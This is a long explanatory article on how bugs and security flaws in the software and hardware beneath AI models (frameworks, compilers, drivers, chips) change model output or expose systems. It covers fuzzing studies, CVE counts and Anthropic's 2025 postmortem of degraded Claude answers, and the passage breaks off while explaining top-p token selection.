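# Bugs and security vulnerabilities that AI systems inherit from deep learning frameworks, hardware and operating systems

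## What a deployed model runs on, and how faults below it reach its output

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, together with a description of the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The framework, compiler, libraries, driver, operating system and hardware that carry out this arithmetic are called the stack. Companies that deploy a model build very little of the stack. They get the rest from open-source projects, chip makers and cloud providers, and inherit its bugs and security holes. One of those faults can change the model's answers or let an intruder into the machine without changing the weights.

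*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) traces the dependencies of 48 open-source projects in production use, covering everything from data collection to serving. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. A server that only answers questions needs less code than that, but still far more than any one team could read.

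### One request, from top to bottom

When a user types a question into a chatbot that runs on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the question first reaches an inference server. This software loads the model and uses it to answer requests. vLLM and SGLang are two popular open-source examples. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes how it divides the work among processes. An API server process receives the request and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works on. An engine core process schedules requests and manages the cache of intermediate results from earlier tokens. Each GPU has its own worker process, which loads weights and runs the model, so a machine that spreads one model over four GPUs runs six processes in all. Users depend on the inference server to keep their conversations separate and to accept only legitimate requests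 from the network.

The worker process calls a framework, the library in which developers write and run models. vLLM uses PyTorch to run on chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Intel and Amazon, according to the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts both projects. Company engineers and volunteers write PyTorch and change it constantly. The PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI* reports 4,415 commits (saved changes to the code) in the second quarter of 2026.

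A framework breaks the model into operators, single mathematical steps such as matrix multiplication. *Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces a toy model that adds two arrays of numbers, passes the sum through a linear layer and sets negative values to zero. PyTorch translates the Python code into three operators in its C++ core: `aten::add`, `aten::addmm` and `aten::relu`. It then sends each operator to a kernel, the program that carries it out on a particular accelerator (a chip built for neural-network arithmetic). On an NVIDIA GPU, `aten::relu` goes to a kernel named `relu_cuda`. Wen and colleagues counted 488 operators with hardware support on NVIDIA's chips, so each vendor has hundreds of kernels to get right. PyTorch's contributors write some kernels, chip makers write others, and inference-server projects add faster ones of their own.

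A compiler often sits between the operators and the chip. It rewrites a model's computation into faster machine instructions for one kind of hardware, for instance by merging several operators into one kernel or reordering steps. Users expect the compiled model to run faster and give the same answers. Many kernels call GPU libraries from the chip maker, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS or AMD's rocBLAS for matrix multiplication. cuBLAS is closed source, so outsiders can test it but cannot read its code.

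The chip maker also writes the driver, which starts kernels on the GPU and allocates GPU memory. Much of the driver runs inside the operating-system kernel, the core of the operating system, with full privileges over the machine. The operating system is usually Linux, which thousands of developers at many companies maintain. It is meant to keep programs and users out of each other's files and memory, and a cloud provider that rents one machine to several customers depends heavily on this separation.

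The chip and its memory are the bottom layer. NVIDIA, AMD and Google design accelerators, manufacturers such as TSMC make them, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make the memory that holds the weights and the conversation. All the software above relies on the chip to multiply correctly and on the memory to return each bit as it was stored. Many chips use an error-correcting code (ECC), whose extra bits let the hardware detect or repair flipped bits in memory, but ECC does not catch wrong results from an arithmetic unit.

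The result then returns up the stack as a score for every possible next token. The server picks a token, turns it into text and repeats the process for the next one. A reply of several hundred tokens takes about as many passes through the stack, and an error in an early token becomes part of the input for all the later ones.

### Three kinds of fault

A wrong-result bug is a coding mistake that makes a calculation come out wrong with no attacker involved. One example is the compiler error that degraded Anthropic's Claude in 2025. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to break a security guarantee, such as the guarantee that opening a file does not run a stranger's program. Python's pickle format, long common for model files, does not guarantee this. A physical fault is in the hardware and makes correct code give a wrong result. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the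 hardware raises no error signal.

A bug that produces wrong results may also be a security problem. Wen and colleagues ran 100,000 synthetic models on five vendors' chips and found that AMD's platform reported about 1,700 fewer out-of-bounds errors than NVIDIA's. These errors occur when a program reaches past the end of an array. Many of the models that stopped with an error on NVIDIA ran to the end on AMD, with output that could pass for correct. For an ordinary user this is a wrong-result bug, but Wen and colleagues also call it a potential security problem, because a program that can reach outside its own data may reach someone else's.

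A fault's cause is distinct from the symptom that operators notice, which is often a crash. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted 929 bug reports from five inference engines, filed up to December 2024, and found that 65% described crashes and 13% unexpected output. The true share of crashes is probably lower, since crashes are hard to miss and so more likely to be reported.

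A wrong answer without warning is much easier to miss than a crash. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which leave an error message or a hung process, from silent bugs, which leave no such sign and so tend to persist into applications built on the libraries. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent bug in vLLM that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while the server reported no error. Given an arithmetic problem about a food order, the model answered $29 in a reference implementation and $100 in vLLM, with neat step-by-step working both times. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they traced the bug to a misuse of sliding-window attention, which limits how many earlier tokens a layer uses.

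Gu and colleagues also studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang. They attributed 30.6% to the server's logic, 25.5% to how developers had defined or configured the model, 24.5% to kernels, and 19.4% to numerical precision, with no mistake in the logic. The symptoms gave little indication of which layer had caused the error.

Vulnerabilities have two worse outcomes. One is a data leak, which can expose a customer's prompts or the model's weights. The other is an attacker gaining control of the machine, in the worst case through remote code execution, which means running commands of their choice on it over a network. Neither has to change the model's answers, so someone who tests the model only by asking it questions can miss both.

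### Rounding

Some differences in output occur without any fault. Neural networks calculate mostly in floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that holds its digits. The fraction can hold only a limited number of digits, so the hardware rounds most results to the nearest number the format can represent.

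The fp32 format takes 32 bits. Both fp16 and bf16 take 16, which halves the memory that a model's weights need. bf16 keeps the exponent of fp32, and so nearly its whole range, and pays for this with digits. The last column below shows what becomes of the number 1.00012, an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Next number above 1 | 1.00012 becomes |
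|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.00000012 | 1.00012004 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1.00098 | 1 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.0078 | 1 |

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In fp32,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In ordinary arithmetic both lines give 1. But fp32 holds only about seven decimal digits, and around 100 million the numbers it can store are 8 apart. The bracket in the second line should come to −99,999,999, but fp32 rounds it to −100,000,000, the nearest number it can store, so the 1 is lost before the last addition.

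In bf16, the order of addition can change the total even with much smaller numbers. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next number bf16 can represent, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back down to 1, and it does so again after 0.0027 is added.

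A matrix multiplication in a large model sums thousands of products for each number in its result, and a GPU may split such a sum among its cores. Yuan and colleagues attribute changes in the order of addition from one run to the next to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this, reporting that the same bf16 matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gives the same bits every time. It attributes the variation instead to batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Kernels divide their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The test covers a single operation, but the post adds that the kernels in a language model's normal forward calculation do not depend on which thread finishes first.

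PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021) warns that results are not guaranteed to be bitwise identical between releases, between platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU given the same inputs.

Such differences are usually far too small to notice. They matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run; in another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The server took the top token each time, so the two answers diverged from that point. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) traces this process backwards in five open models, from the changed token, through the layers where errors accumulate, to the rounding in the hardware.

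Yuan and colleagues then measured how this affects test scores. They ran each model under 12 settings, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes, and always took the most probable token. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in bf16 and did not vary in fp32. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On the larger MATH500 set, the same model's standard deviation in bf16 was about 1 point. Ordinary chat models, which write shorter answers, also varied less on AIME.

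### Why neural networks hide small errors

Unlike a payroll program, which an accountant can check against its specification, a neural network gets its behaviour from training, and nobody can write down the exact output that a given input should produce. Liu and colleagues faced this problem when defining incorrect output from an inference engine, and settled on five warning signs: garbled characters, incoherent text, answers that change between setups with all randomness switched off, abnormal length, and endless repetition. A fluent answer with a wrong number in it shows none of these signs unless someone runs the same prompt on another setup and compares the answers.

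Networks also tolerate imprecision, and engineers use that to gain speed. Newer NVIDIA GPUs have a fast mode, TF32, that reads only the first 10 bits of each input's fraction. According to PyTorch's documentation, multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix in this mode may change its values, when it should leave them unchanged, yet most networks train just as well. A faulty kernel that introduced errors of about that size would go unnoticed just as easily.

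So people judge networks by the share of test questions they get right, and that measure is noisy. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of hard science questions, has 198 questions, so a model that scores around 75% has a standard error of about 3 points from chance alone. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports average scores between 74% and 80% for one model under different prompts and sampling settings. That spread was not statistically significant, and scores varied by a similar amount when nothing changed. A bug that lowered the model's score by 2 points would be indistinguishable from this noise.

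### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Vulnerabilities, at least, have a public register. Each known vulnerability can receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone who discusses it means the same flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as a severity score and whether a patch exists (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*). The usual score is CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. It is higher if an attacker can work over a network, needs no password, needs no help from the victim, or can do more damage. Scores of 9 and above count as critical.

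The CVE register is incomplete. Lai and colleagues searched the code changes of five open-source libraries, including TensorFlow and PyTorch, up to January 2023 and analysed 3,049 vulnerabilities, compared with 443 official CVEs. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions on the developer platforms Hugging Face and GitHub, of which fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number. Many of those discussions may be questions or duplicates, so that figure is weak evidence of how many real flaws lack a number. Bugs that produce wrong results don't qualify for a CVE unless an attacker can exploit them. The vLLM bug that affected Gemma 3 could greatly reduce a model's accuracy without ever appearing in a vulnerability scan.

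### The assessed system and the deployed one

A benchmark or an audit tests a model on one stack. People then report the result under the model's name and apply it to the same model on other stacks.

Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, keeping everything else constant and averaging scores over four runs. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Possible causes include the inference engine, outdated templates for formatting the conversation, the hardware, and the way a host splits the model over its GPUs, though this last effect is small. In one case, the setting for how long the model should reason never reached the host, and the model performed identically at all three levels. Part of the gap doesn't reflect wrong computation, because some hosts refused requests or cut replies short, and Epoch AI scored failed requests as wrong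 answers. Hosts also did noticeably worse with a newer model than with an established one, which is a problem because evaluators want to test new models as early as possible.

Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how the company compared its own service with third-party hosts after users complained of odd benchmark scores for the open Kimi models. It found widespread differences and traced a significant portion of the complaints to wrong sampling settings, though other anomalies were subtler. Hosts may also alter a model on purpose without changing its name. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists quantization (storing the weights in fewer bits), watermarking and further training among the possible changes.

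The same gap develops over time on a single machine. vLLM releases a new version about every two weeks, so a deployment that keeps up to date will be running different software from the audited stack within a month. Kimi published a set of tests that others can use to check their own setups, which takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The tests only compare the model's answers and tool calls with reference results, so a host would still pass even if an attacker could easily exploit its driver and operating system.

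## Bugs in the operators of PyTorch and TensorFlow

A model in PyTorch or TensorFlow consists largely of calls to operators, so a fault in one operator can affect every model that uses it. Operators can be hard to test thoroughly. A convolution, which slides a small grid of weights over an image, has a stride, padding, dilation and number of channel groups that can be combined in far more ways than anyone could test by hand. Developers' hand-written tests tend to use ordinary settings, so researchers use fuzzers, which generate large numbers of unusual inputs and check for failures.

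### How GPU-Fuzz looks for memory errors

Many framework fuzzers generate new networks by rearranging layers. *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead varies the parameters of one operator at a time, because these determine which memory addresses a GPU kernel reads and writes. It looks for kernels that access memory outside their arrays or at misaligned addresses.

Purely random parameters would waste most of the effort, since frameworks reject invalid combinations. Two of the researchers therefore spent about a month reading documentation and wrote down 45 constraints for 13 operators. The main constraint for a convolution links the height of the output to the height of the input:

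H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

P is the padding added at each edge, K is the height of the grid of weights, D is the spacing between the grid's rows, and S is the stride, the number of rows the grid moves at each step. With P = 1, K = 5, D = 1 and S = 1, an input 128 rows high gives an output of 126 rows.

A constraint solver called Z3 then finds values that satisfy all the rules. Such solvers tend to return a single boundary value, such as 0 when the rule is x ≥ 0. GPU-Fuzz therefore picks one parameter at random after each solution, forbids its current value and solves again. The forbidden values accumulate, so the search moves to combinations it has not tried.

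GPU-Fuzz translates each solution into calls to PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle (Baidu's framework) and runs them on an NVIDIA H100, where NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer reports invalid memory accesses. The check doesn't require the operator's correct output, because a write outside the array is wrong whatever value is written.

The search found 13 previously unknown bugs, seven in PyTorch, two in TensorFlow and four in PaddlePaddle. The paper's conclusion describes most of them as silent memory errors, but only five in its list fit that description. Those five, all in PyTorch, were invalid memory accesses that caused no error in the framework. Two other bugs were also invalid memory accesses, and the remaining six all stopped with an error. Developers had confirmed 11 of the 13 and fixed another by the time of writing. The tested PyTorch version, 2.3.1, was several releases old by then.

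Li and colleagues also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, which generates whole networks. They ran each tool on PyTorch five times, for four hours each time. NNSmith reported an average of 296 problems per run. Nearly all were numerical disagreements, and none were memory errors. GPU-Fuzz reported an average of 106 per run, with 26 memory errors and 80 configuration errors. These counts probably include many repeats of the same fault, because the whole project produced 13 distinct bugs.

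### From a stride of 200 to an invalid write

One of the PyTorch bugs is in `ConvTranspose2d`, a transposed convolution, which networks use to enlarge images. GPU-Fuzz gave it an input with 10 channels, 40,000 rows and 2 columns, and a stride of 200 in both directions. In a transposed convolution the stride spreads the input out, so 40,000 rows become about 8 million, 2 columns become a little over 200, and each output channel holds about 1.6 billion numbers.

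PyTorch's C++ code stores the number of elements to process in a 64-bit integer, then copies it into a 32-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 2,147,483,647. A count of 3 billion, for example, would become −1,294,967,296. PyTorch uses the resulting count to decide how many GPU threads to start. Each thread calculates where to write its number, and Compute Sanitizer detected one thread writing four bytes outside the allocated memory.

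Li and colleagues write that the damaged count makes the group of threads too small, and that threads then calculate positions beyond the end of the array. This explanation is probably incomplete, since too few threads would normally just leave part of the output unwritten. The bad address was before the nearest allocated memory, which would fit a position that had itself wrapped round to a negative number. Li and colleagues also describe the symptom inconsistently, calling the corruption silent in the case study but recording an error from NVIDIA's cuBLAS library in the list of bugs.

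A stride of 200 is very unusual, but it is not unusual for a tensor (an array of numbers) to have more than 2.1 billion elements. For example, a language model that scores 16,384 tokens against a vocabulary of 131,072 produces 2,147,483,648 scores, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer.

Integer overflow is also an old problem in these libraries. *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues) examined 683 vulnerability fixes in seven libraries up to September 2021. Overflow accounted for 63 of TensorFlow's 70 numerical vulnerabilities and 18 of PyTorch's 27.

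### Testing without a correct answer

Compute Sanitizer cannot detect an incorrect value written to a valid memory address. To find such errors without a known correct answer, testers use differential testing, in which they compute the result in two ways and investigate any disagreement.

The most common version runs the same model in two frameworks. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation*, look for a crash or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0) that appears in one framework and not in another. For ordinary numbers, they take the average difference D between the two frameworks' outputs at each layer and calculate how sharply it changes from the previous layer:

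R = |D − D_previous| / (D_previous + 0.0000001)

They report a possible bug if R exceeds 1,000. This high threshold prevents false alarms from rounding differences, but it also misses real errors. If the average difference at one layer is 0.00001, the test reports a possible bug only when the average at the next layer exceeds about 0.01. Averaging also hides isolated errors, since one wrong number in a million barely changes the mean. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements* (Zou, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the largest difference in the final output, which detects a single bad value but is also more sensitive to a single large rounding difference.

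Comparing the outputs of two frameworks cannot reveal a mistake that both share. Mu and colleagues altered PatchCore, a model that detects anomalies in images, and got NaN from both PyTorch and MindSpore, Huawei's framework. They found the fault only when they changed the hardware and got infinity on a newer NVIDIA GPU and an ordinary number on Huawei's Ascend 910. Developers concluded that the underlying framework's design was wrong. PyTorch and TensorFlow also both call NVIDIA's cuDNN for convolutions, so a cuDNN bug could give both the same wrong answer.

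Comparing a framework's CPU and GPU results avoids converting the model, and the two kernels usually have separate code. The same method can be used to compare chips from different makers. The comparison misses faults in code that the two kernels share, such as the part that computes the output's shape, and it doesn't show which result is wrong. Li and colleagues suggest using a trusted CPU implementation as the reference for GPU kernels, but CPU kernels also have bugs. *Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in PyTorch's `AvgPool3d`, an operator that averages neighbouring values in three-dimensional data.

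That bug affected only the backward pass, which calculates gradients, the quantities that tell training how to adjust the weights. In one memory layout, PyTorch stores the gradients for several samples one after another. To reach sample number n, counting from 0, the kernel should skip this many values:

n × depth × height × width × channels

The faulty kernel left out the depth when calculating where each sample's data began. This didn't affect sample 0, whose data comes first. For sample 1, the kernel started reading at the second depth slice of sample 0, so it computed sample 1's gradients from sample 0's data. Nothing crashed, and the operator's output in the forward pass was correct.

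Gradients offer another check. PyTorch's `gradcheck` function moves an input slightly up and down, measures how much the output changes, and compares the result with the gradient that the framework calculates automatically:

(f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε ≈ f′(x)

This check would have exposed the `AvgPool3d` bug on a batch of two samples in the right layout, but not on a batch of one. It also can't detect an operator whose output and gradient are wrong in a consistent way. If an operator should return x² but returns 2x², and its gradient is 4x, the gradient matches the estimate and the operator passes. The estimate needs 64-bit numbers to be accurate, so the check may also run a different kernel from the 16-bit one in the deployed model.

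Testers can also compare two formulas within one framework that should give the same result. For instance, A(B + C) should match AB + AC apart from rounding. Mu and colleagues mention a fuzzer, Gandalf, that uses 15 such relations. But this check would miss a bug that made the multiplication kernel double every result, because both sides would double and still match.

### How well mutation-based testing works

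Comparing frameworks requires models to run on them, and many fuzzers create these by mutating published models, which means adding, removing or altering layers. Mu and colleagues reran three such tools, CRADLE, LEMON and COMET, on 23 models and newer versions of the frameworks. CRADLE, which compares models without mutating them, found nothing. LEMON reported two crashes, both false alarms, and two NaN bugs, one of which developers confirmed. COMET reported 320 crashes, but only six distinct ones remained after manual inspection, and developers confirmed three. It also found seven NaN cases, which led to four confirmed bug reports. None of the tools found two frameworks returning different ordinary numbers, the kind of error that users are least likely to notice.

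Mutating models to find framework bugs can break the models themselves. Between 16% and 36% of the mutated models, depending on the type of mutation, crashed or gave outputs outside the valid range for reasons unrelated to any framework bug. Converting models between frameworks can also fail, and in one set of experiments none of the mutated models could run in TensorFlow. Developers also ignored many bug reports because the mutated models looked nothing like the ones people use.

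Mu and colleagues then adjusted COMET to imitate the changes developers make, and found seven more bugs, all of which developers confirmed. One was a MindSpore operator that ran about 46% slower than PyTorch's version. Results from newer fuzzers suggest that the approach can still improve. Zou and colleagues, who favour fast models that combine many operators, reported 19 new crashes, 16 of them confirmed, and 175 cases of NaN or inconsistent output.

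### Finding bugs by reading the code

A fuzzer can only find a bug if it generates an input that triggers the bug and has a way to recognise the failure. Yang and colleagues' PHOENIX avoids both requirements by having a language model read PyTorch's source code without running it. GPT-5.4 summarises each of 40 past bug fixes and 16 general categories of security weakness as a pattern, and names a PyTorch function where something similar might occur. The system retrieves that function's code, and the model writes a structured record of how a tensor's shape, data type, memory layout and other properties pass between Python, C++ and GPU code. The model then checks whether the receiving code assumes something that the sending code does not guarantee.

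PHOENIX raised 36 alarms, and Yang and colleagues judged 31 of them to be real bugs. PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 and accepted 20 patches. Two conventional code analysers, Bandit and the Clang Static Analyzer, raised 390 alarms between them, of which one was real. Without the retrieval step, the model found only 17 bugs and raised 26 false alarms, because it reasoned about code that did not exist.

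One of the bugs was a missing pair of brackets in PyTorch's code for GPUs that share memory. To find how many channels fit in a buffer, the code should divide the buffer's size by (4 × the number of processes). Without the brackets, it divided by 4 and then multiplied by the number of processes. With eight processes, the limit was 64 times too high, and the code could accept a channel number well beyond the end of the buffer. A fuzzer would need a multi-GPU setup to trigger this bug.

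In the same study, TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, two fuzzers that also use language models, found 20 bugs between them, only one of which was among PHOENIX's 31, so code reading and fuzzing seem to find largely different bugs. The totals don't measure how dangerous the bugs are, because PHOENIX's list includes inefficient algorithms and faulty diagnostic information as well as wrong results and memory errors.

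### What developers and users report

Bug reports come from people doing ordinary work, so they show a different mix of bugs than fuzzers do. Mu and colleagues took 3,000 reports that developers had marked as important, 1,000 each from PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore up to the end of 2023, and had six trained volunteers classify them. About 26% of the reports concerned crashes, 10% concerned incorrect or inconsistent output, including NaN, and 7% concerned abnormal training loss or poor evaluation scores. Liu and colleagues found a similar share of unexpected output, 13%, in inference engines.

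Two surveys from 2025 cover DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, frameworks that spread a large model over many GPUs. Their samples hardly overlap, because one contains only bugs that developers fixed in the framework's code and the other excludes those bugs.

*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 bugs with a linked code fix, only nine of them from Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect behaviour without a crash, and failure to build the software. The main causes were misuse of programming interfaces, configuration errors, incorrect implementation and missing checks on inputs. Almost any cause could produce any of the common symptoms, which makes diagnosis slow. In one DeepSpeed case, users saw warnings about a feature they had switched off. The warnings appeared because the framework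 sent fp16 data between GPUs as if it were bf16, which produced infinite gradients.

Several bugs in this sample could spoil a training run or a test without stopping it. A data loader in Colossal-AI repeatedly fed the model the same prompts. DeepSpeed gave different answers to identical inputs even with a fixed random seed, and the fix took about two weeks and 1,155 lines of changes. Most repairs were much smaller, and 48% changed no more than ten lines.

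*A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examined 849 issues that users resolved without changing the framework. Half arose during training and evaluation, and a quarter during installation. Managing versions and dependencies resolved 37%. About 10% concerned inference, and 11.6% of those, roughly ten cases, involved outputs that differed between devices. Most of these issues are closer to faulty setups than to faulty operators, but a user who gets wrong results can't easily tell which is the cause.

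### Why TensorFlow has far more CVEs

By January 2023 TensorFlow had 407 official CVEs and PyTorch had one. The gap is much smaller in the code changes that Lai and colleagues picked out by security-related words, such as "crash" and "overflow", and then reviewed by hand:

| Library | Vulnerabilities found in code changes | Official CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
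| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |

TensorFlow had about ten times as many vulnerabilities as PyTorch by this count, but 407 times as many CVEs. Even the tenfold difference may be too large, because Lai and colleagues tuned their search words on TensorFlow's advisories. Across the five libraries, the largest group of causes was poor control of resources such as memory and tensors, with 950 cases. Failing to check a tensor's shape is one example.

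Disclosure habits explain much of the gap. TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects to maintain its own security advisories. Its 2022 list includes a null-pointer error and several crashes marked as discovered internally. Other projects fix such bugs without requesting a CVE number.

The written security policies explain less of the gap. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, treats models as programs, so running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. The maintainers do not count problems with untrusted models, untrusted inputs, data privacy or distributed features as vulnerabilities in PyTorch. GitLab's *PyTorch* page records that an advisory about PyTorch's system for calls between machines was later withdrawn because it described known functionality. But the PyTorch package in Debian 12, a Linux version from June 2023, contains only a short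 notice, PyTorch's *Reporting Security Issues*, which has no such exclusions and links to Meta's rules on what not to report. PyTorch therefore probably added the longer list of exclusions after the gap had opened. An older version of TensorFlow's policy also described models as programs, yet TensorFlow still issued hundreds of CVEs. The current version keeps the principle and adds guidelines on what counts as a vulnerability.

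PyTorch had more CVEs than TensorFlow in 2025, the reverse of 2022. stack.watch, a site that tracks CVEs, lists three for PyTorch in 2024 and 16 in 2025, but only three for TensorFlow between July 2024 and September 2025.

### Can an attacker reach the operator?

One argument against counting every crash as a vulnerability is that an attacker often cannot cause it. For example, a model's author sets the stride of a convolution, and someone who only sends the model an image cannot change that setting. An attacker who can supply the whole model may already be able to run code through the model file, in which case a memory error in an operator gains them little. One of PyTorch's 2025 CVEs is for a crash in a max-pooling operator that requires local access to the machine. Corgea, a security company, rates the bug's severity as 3.3 out of 10. Debian marks its PyTorch packages as vulnerable but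 has issued no security advisory.

This argument is weaker when the attacker controls the data. GCVE's *Incomplete validation in `SparseAdd`* (2021) describes a TensorFlow operator that adds two sparse tensors, which store only their non-zero values. The operator did not check whether its inputs were empty or whether their dimensions matched, so bad inputs could make it write outside its allocated memory. A service that passed customers' tensors straight to it would be exposed. Lai and colleagues also cite a TensorFlow flaw in which an input to a recurrent layer, which handles sequences step by step, could crash the process.

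Operator bugs also matter more when model files cannot run code, because a memory error in an operator may then be the attacker's next best option. PyTorch's maintainers recommend loading only a model's weights to prevent files from running code, and they treat failures of that protection as vulnerabilities. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives one such failure a severity score of 8.8. Li and colleagues demonstrated only an out-of-bounds write, but they cite earlier research showing that GPUs do not stop a program from overwriting its own instructions, so such a write could in principle change what a kernel does.

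Reachability matters much less to someone who relies on a model's answers. The `AvgPool3d` bug could corrupt training without any attacker. Official records occasionally include bugs of this kind, although a CVE generally requires a security risk. DepScope, which collects advisories for software packages, lists an advisory for a PyTorch distance function that gave incorrect results. TensorFlow received a CVE in September 2025 because a compiled `Embedding` layer, which turns tokens into vectors, produced random output. Its severity score was 6.5, almost twice that of PyTorch's max-pooling crash.

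## A compiler error that degraded Claude in 2025

In August and September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, attributes the problem to three separate faults in the systems that serve the models, one of which was a compiler bug.

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers can use the models directly through Anthropic or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, so engineers have to check each change on every platform.

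### Three overlapping faults

On 5 August, Anthropic's routing software began mistakenly sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over servers, accidentally made the fault much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

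About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A low error rate can affect many users if each sends many messages. If each message independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one error. But the actual errors clustered, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the previous message.

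The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an early notice in which Anthropic said the trouble with Opus 4.1 lasted from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August.

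At almost the same time, Anthropic released new code for choosing tokens, and it triggered a bug in XLA, the compiler for TPUs. The dates below come from Anthropic, except the last, which comes from FAUN.dev (2025), a news site for developers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Anthropic adds a workaround for a token-selection fault on TPUs |
| 5 August 2025 | The routing fault begins |
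| 25 August | The faulty TPU configuration begins to corrupt output |
| 25 or 26 August | New token-selection code exposes the compiler bug |
| 29 August | The load-balancing change worsens the routing fault, and complaints spike |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the faulty TPU configuration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and withdraws the token-selection code from Haiku 3.5 |
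| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the token-selection code from Opus 3 |
| 16 September | The routing fix reaches all of Anthropic's own services and Vertex AI |
| 18 September | The routing fix reaches all of Bedrock |

Anthropic gives both 25 and 26 August as the date it deployed the new token-selection code. In an earlier status notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, Anthropic described a bug that affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from 26 August to 5 September and said it was resolved. On 12 September, Anthropic removed the same code from Opus 3 because users had reported problems consistent with the compiler bug.

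### How a model picks its next token

The server first converts the model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. At a temperature of zero the formula no longer works, so the server takes the token with the highest score.

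At higher temperatures, the server draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny chance, and over a long answer one of them would eventually come up. Top-p selection prevents most of these accidents. The server ranks the tokens, adds up their probabilities from the top, and discards the remaining tokens once the total reaches a threshold. Anthropic typically uses 0.99 or 0.999.

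Suppose the five most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.025 and 0.003, and all the others share the remaining 0.002. The first three add up to 0.97 and the first four to 0.995. With a threshold of 0.99, the server keeps the first four tokens and draws one of them.

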